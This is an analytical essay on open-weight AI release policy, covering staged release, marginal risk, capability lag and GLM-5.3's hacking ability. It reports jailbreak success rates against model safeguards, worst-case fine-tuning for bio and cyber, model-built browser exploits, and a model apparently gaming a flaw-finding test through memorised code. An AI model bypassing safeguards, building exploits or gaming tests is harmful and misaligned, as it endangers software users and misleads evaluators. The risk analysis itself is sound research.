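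Deleting modules would presumably not stop a user from pasting the missing facts into the prompt either. It could also hinder cybersecurity defenders. Hugging Face was able to use GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in because the model could interpret attacks, and a version without its cybersecurity module might have been useless for the job.

### What staged release buys

A developer can leave the model unchanged and stage its release, widening access step by step and looking for harm between steps.

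OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news and spam. It published the smallest of four sizes in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But a staged release delays access only until someone else publishes an equally good model, and two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own replica of the full model in August.

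Z.ai staged access to its model GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on August 14, 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested the model in the meantime. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports this warning but suggests, based on early tests of other open models, that the alarm may be greater than the threat warrants. It also contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

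The licence on the published GLM-5.3 weights adds little protection. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), it requires a security review only of organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. This covers a few very large companies but not small criminal groups, which would ignore a licence anyway.

Giving partners a model two weeks before its weights are published can help in cybersecurity. They can use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers get the same tool, although many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a fix. In biology, where defences take years, a delay of weeks would help almost not at all.

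A more basic problem is that the trial and the release happen under different conditions. During the trial, people use the model on the developer's terms, with safeguards on and their use monitored, but after publication they can alter it in private. A trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence about altered versions, unless the testers also remove the safeguards and see what the model can do without them. If problems appear after publication, the developer cannot return to an earlier stage.

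Some partial technical measures would delay the last step of a staged release further. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep a few on its own server, so that nobody else can run the whole model alone. Casper and colleagues note that running a model this way is slow, and that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, at least in small models. Encrypted models that run only with the developer's cooperation have so far been practical only at tens of millions of parameters.

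### Tiered access and mandatory tests

If publishing the weights is the step that can't be undone, a developer can skip it for some models and still share them widely. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers publish green models in full. Yellow models get restricted or staged release, for example to vetted researchers or through an API while the developer decides whether to publish the weights. Red models stay unpublished until a new assessment clears them. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities. Their only advice for a model found to be red after publication is to turn to measures by hosting sites and others.

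Z.ai put its name to the framework, which is notable because the company publishes the weights of its best models. The framework presents Z.ai's own handling of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but this is not an independent assessment. It covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control, because it finds no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, since open models come with "no undo button". They argue that any voluntary scheme is weak because one company can withhold a model it considers too dangerous while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. This is the main argument for mandatory tests, which Amodei proposes. A rule in one country would not be enough, because people can download weights from anywhere.

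Supporters of mandatory tests still have to say what the tests should measure. For open models, Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test after hostile fine-tuning. GLM-5.3 shows why testing only the released version is not enough. Z.ai made it purely by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, so another well-equipped team could have tried something similar. Results also depend on the attacker testers imagine. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants testers to specify the attacker's skills, money, time and other resources in advance. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's parliament in February that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

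The pass mark is an even harder problem. If the test measures what a model can do once its safeguards are removed, an open model can pass only if it lacks the dangerous ability. A closed model with the same ability could pass, because its filters count. Frank's fear of a de facto ban is therefore justified, at least for models above a certain level of ability. The test's supporters could reply that this is the intention, and that a developer who wants to publish can remove the ability first. Data filtering makes that at least imaginable for biology, but nobody has yet shown how to remove hacking ability without also removing the skills that defenders need.

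## How much risk does a release add?

Supporters of open weights often object that a model's dangerous abilities matter only if people couldn't get the same help elsewhere. Researchers call what a release adds its marginal risk. It is the harm to expect if the developer publishes the weights, minus the harm to expect if it doesn't:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

The E stands for expected value, which weights each possible harm by its likelihood. Expected harm without the release is well above zero, because criminals already have search engines, hacking tools, closed models and older open models. If a new model only repeats what a search engine would find, publishing it adds almost no risk, even if its answers look alarming. The result can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

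### The six-step framework

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in 2024, borrowing from the way computer security experts analyse threats. Anyone who wants to show that open models make some kind of misuse worse should:

1. name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters and laws
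4. give evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and bioweapons had no evidence for step 4. The one on cyberattacks was the 2023 paper by Seger and co-authors that set out the safety objection. Kapoor's group adds that an incomplete study may still be right, but cannot show on its own that open models increase the risk. Most of the group's members are academics, but some are from Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, which all favour openness.

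"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) assesses the marginal risk in two cases. It rates the risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers had used free tools for years, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. It rates the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models run on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims.

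Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumption behind their cybersecurity verdict, as their sixth step requires. They assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that the balance between them would not change dramatically as models improved. That was reasonable in February 2024, but the models of 2026 made it less certain.

The framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to publish. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. Few testers have followed it. Tse and colleagues found in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with closed models and existing tools.

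### NTIA's answer in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, wrote the report that President Biden had ordered from the department. NTIA collected 332 public comments for *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and adopted a strict version of marginal risk. It counted a risk only if open models posed more of it than closed ones, large AI models posed more of it than other technology, and future releases would add to what existing open models had already done. NTIA included the last condition because a restriction works best on weights that nobody has published yet.

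NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out three policies: restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring because it concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence through research, audits and disclosures, evaluate it, and act on it if necessary, possibly by restricting access. The evaluation would include tracking how long open models take to match closed ones. The next administration left release decisions with developers, but government testers have since done a good deal of this tracking.

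NTIA also wrote that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist, though people sometimes conclude from marginal risk that it is.

### The moving baseline

The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that the baseline rises. Each release becomes part of what people already have, so testers compare the next one with a more dangerous world. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and five developers in turn publish models that each add exactly 10%. Every release passes the test, but together they raise the risk by about 61%, since 1.1^5 is about 1.61.

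Bengio and colleagues warned of this in the January 2025 edition of their report, comparing it to a frog in slowly heating water. They want a standard to compare marginal risk against, so that small additions don't lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. In the example, a ceiling of 25% above the starting level would block the third release, which would raise risk to 33% above that level. But regulators would then have to estimate total risk, which is much harder than comparing two models.

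NTIA also admitted a problem of timing. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, and their results provide little information about the next one. Evidence that would justify a restriction might therefore appear only after someone has released a model with the dangerous ability.

Supporters of release can reply that withholding one model doesn't stop the baseline from moving. If a competitor will publish a similar model next month, withholding this one will soon make little difference. A July 2026 column in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to work on cybersecurity instead. Defences also improve between releases, so the added risks may not accumulate as simply as in the example.

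The reply is strong for a developer whose model trails several others. It is much weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of ability, because later developers can all point to that model to justify their own releases. Improving defences also help less in biology than in cybersecurity, because they arrive far more slowly.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system.

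The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" risk level in the company's safety policy. Compared with other open models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

The design is good, but OpenAI judged its own product by its own threshold. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI can monitor o3 users and ban them.

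Comparing gpt-oss with other open models comes closer to measuring marginal risk, and it shows the moving baseline in practice. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So gpt-oss added little, partly because the models people could already download were close to expert level on that test.

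### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag, the time an open model takes to match a closed one, gives some of the warning that NTIA feared would be missing. Testers can study an ability in a closed model before any open model has it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise. It also had them attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then paired each open model with a closed one that did about as well and compared their release dates. The lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open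 models released between January and September 2025.

Two American groups have made similar comparisons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. In October, the research group Epoch AI compared GLM-5.3 with closed frontier models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Open model | Tester and test | Similar closed model | Lag |
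|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber overall | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all abilities | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber index | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

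None of these testers sells a model, though CAISI belongs to a government that spent the summer looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. AISI puts less weight on its network result because it has few such networks, and they lack the alarms and active defenders that a well-run company would have. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

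An attacker with a cheaper model can also afford more attempts. AISI estimated that one attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

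The marginal risk of an open model depends on how well closed models' safeguards work, not only on how far it lags behind them in ability. The testers measured the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. A criminal's realistic alternative to an open model is a closed one with its safeguards on. If those safeguards hold, even an open model that is half a year behind gives the criminal something new, but it adds less if they often fail. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that generally defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The developers can patch these weaknesses, but until they do, an attacker who can't use Claude may use Grok instead.

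### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the hardest test of these arguments. Z.ai published its weights in late August 2026 after a two-week delay. According to Axios, Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that in April the company gave it only to selected defenders. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits (attacks that use a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could be due to chance. In Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) add that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. They conclude that the release significantly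 increases what malicious actors can do, but accept that defenders benefit too.

Anthropic sells a competing product, and its staff chose the techniques. But in September CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The safeguard figures probably matter less, because refusals are easy to remove from any open-weight model.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model refused nothing and completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular has a commercial interest in demand for such tests, but it also reported evidence that some tests can overstate a model's skill at finding flaws. In a separate exercise, the model had to find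 flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, it drew on its memory of the original code. Comparing the altered code with a remembered original is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so such tests can overstate the skill of closed models too.

Epoch AI's experiment came closer to real conditions. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the days between the publication of a security fix for the Firefox browser and its arrival on users' computers. Using only information public at the time, GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack could have read files from the computer of someone who merely visited a web page. It took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, after Epoch AI had spent more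 than $100,000 on preparation. No provider's safeguards intervened. The attacks on the latest versions also needed an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it.

The same approach failed against Chrome, at a similar cost. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. They also didn't run the same attacks with an older open model or a safeguarded closed one, so their experiment shows what can be done with GLM-5.3 but not how much risk its release added. They say that such attacks used to take considerable expertise or special access to frontier models. If so, the release probably added substantial risk, at least from attackers who have neither.

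### Harm outside the laboratory

In early October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models, argued that events had not borne out the alarm. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also wrote that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk. He was answering people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

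Later that month, a wave of critical vulnerabilities surfaced in widely used software, including GitLab, and more hacks were reported. Some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word, since he now expects an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability in measured terms.

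His original inference overlooked the defenders' head start. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, they had used Mythos Preview for months and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, as Fasano and colleagues report. A quiet September after that doesn't show that an open release in April would have been quiet too. A month is also a short time for attackers to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice the attacks.

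The October wave doesn't prove the opposite case either. A newly disclosed vulnerability is a flaw that somebody, often a defender, has found, and Lambert links the wave to AI models in general, not to open ones in particular. Blanco writes that as of October 6 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The evidence from earlier cases is tentative. In 2024, NTIA cited one in which Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login credentials. The July break-in at Hugging Face came from closed models.

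The lack of attacks attributed to open models is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, because misuse of closed models is more likely to be discovered. The developer of a closed model can search its records for an attacker's account. When someone runs an open model on a private machine, no outside company has such records, and the stolen data doesn't show which model the attacker used. Investigators would still notice a large rise in damage, whatever its cause, so the absence of a catastrophe is evidence against the most dramatic predictions.

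The clearest documented harm from open models is still the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent, which Kapoor and colleagues identified in 2024. Withholding the weights of frontier language models would not reduce this harm, because the images come from image generators.

### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and harder to interpret. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. NTIA took the same view of the models of that time but thought later ones might be different, especially if they got better at multi-step reasoning. Zhang notes that by February 2026 Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.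 The tests of that model, like those of several companies' 2025 models, left it unclear whether the danger was real.

GLM-5.2 matched that model in cybersecurity four months later. Whether it did so in biology is unknown, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. But the test measured how readily the model answered and in how much detail, and did not check whether the answers were correct.

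The risk a release adds is harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity testers can let a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Nobody can safely do the same with a pathogen, so biologists rely on written questions and troubleshooting exercises, which leave out most of the laboratory work. Hackers also attack all the time, so an increase would show up within months or years. Biological attacks are so rare that the risk could rise and many years could still pass without one, and a single successful attack could do more damage than years of hacking.
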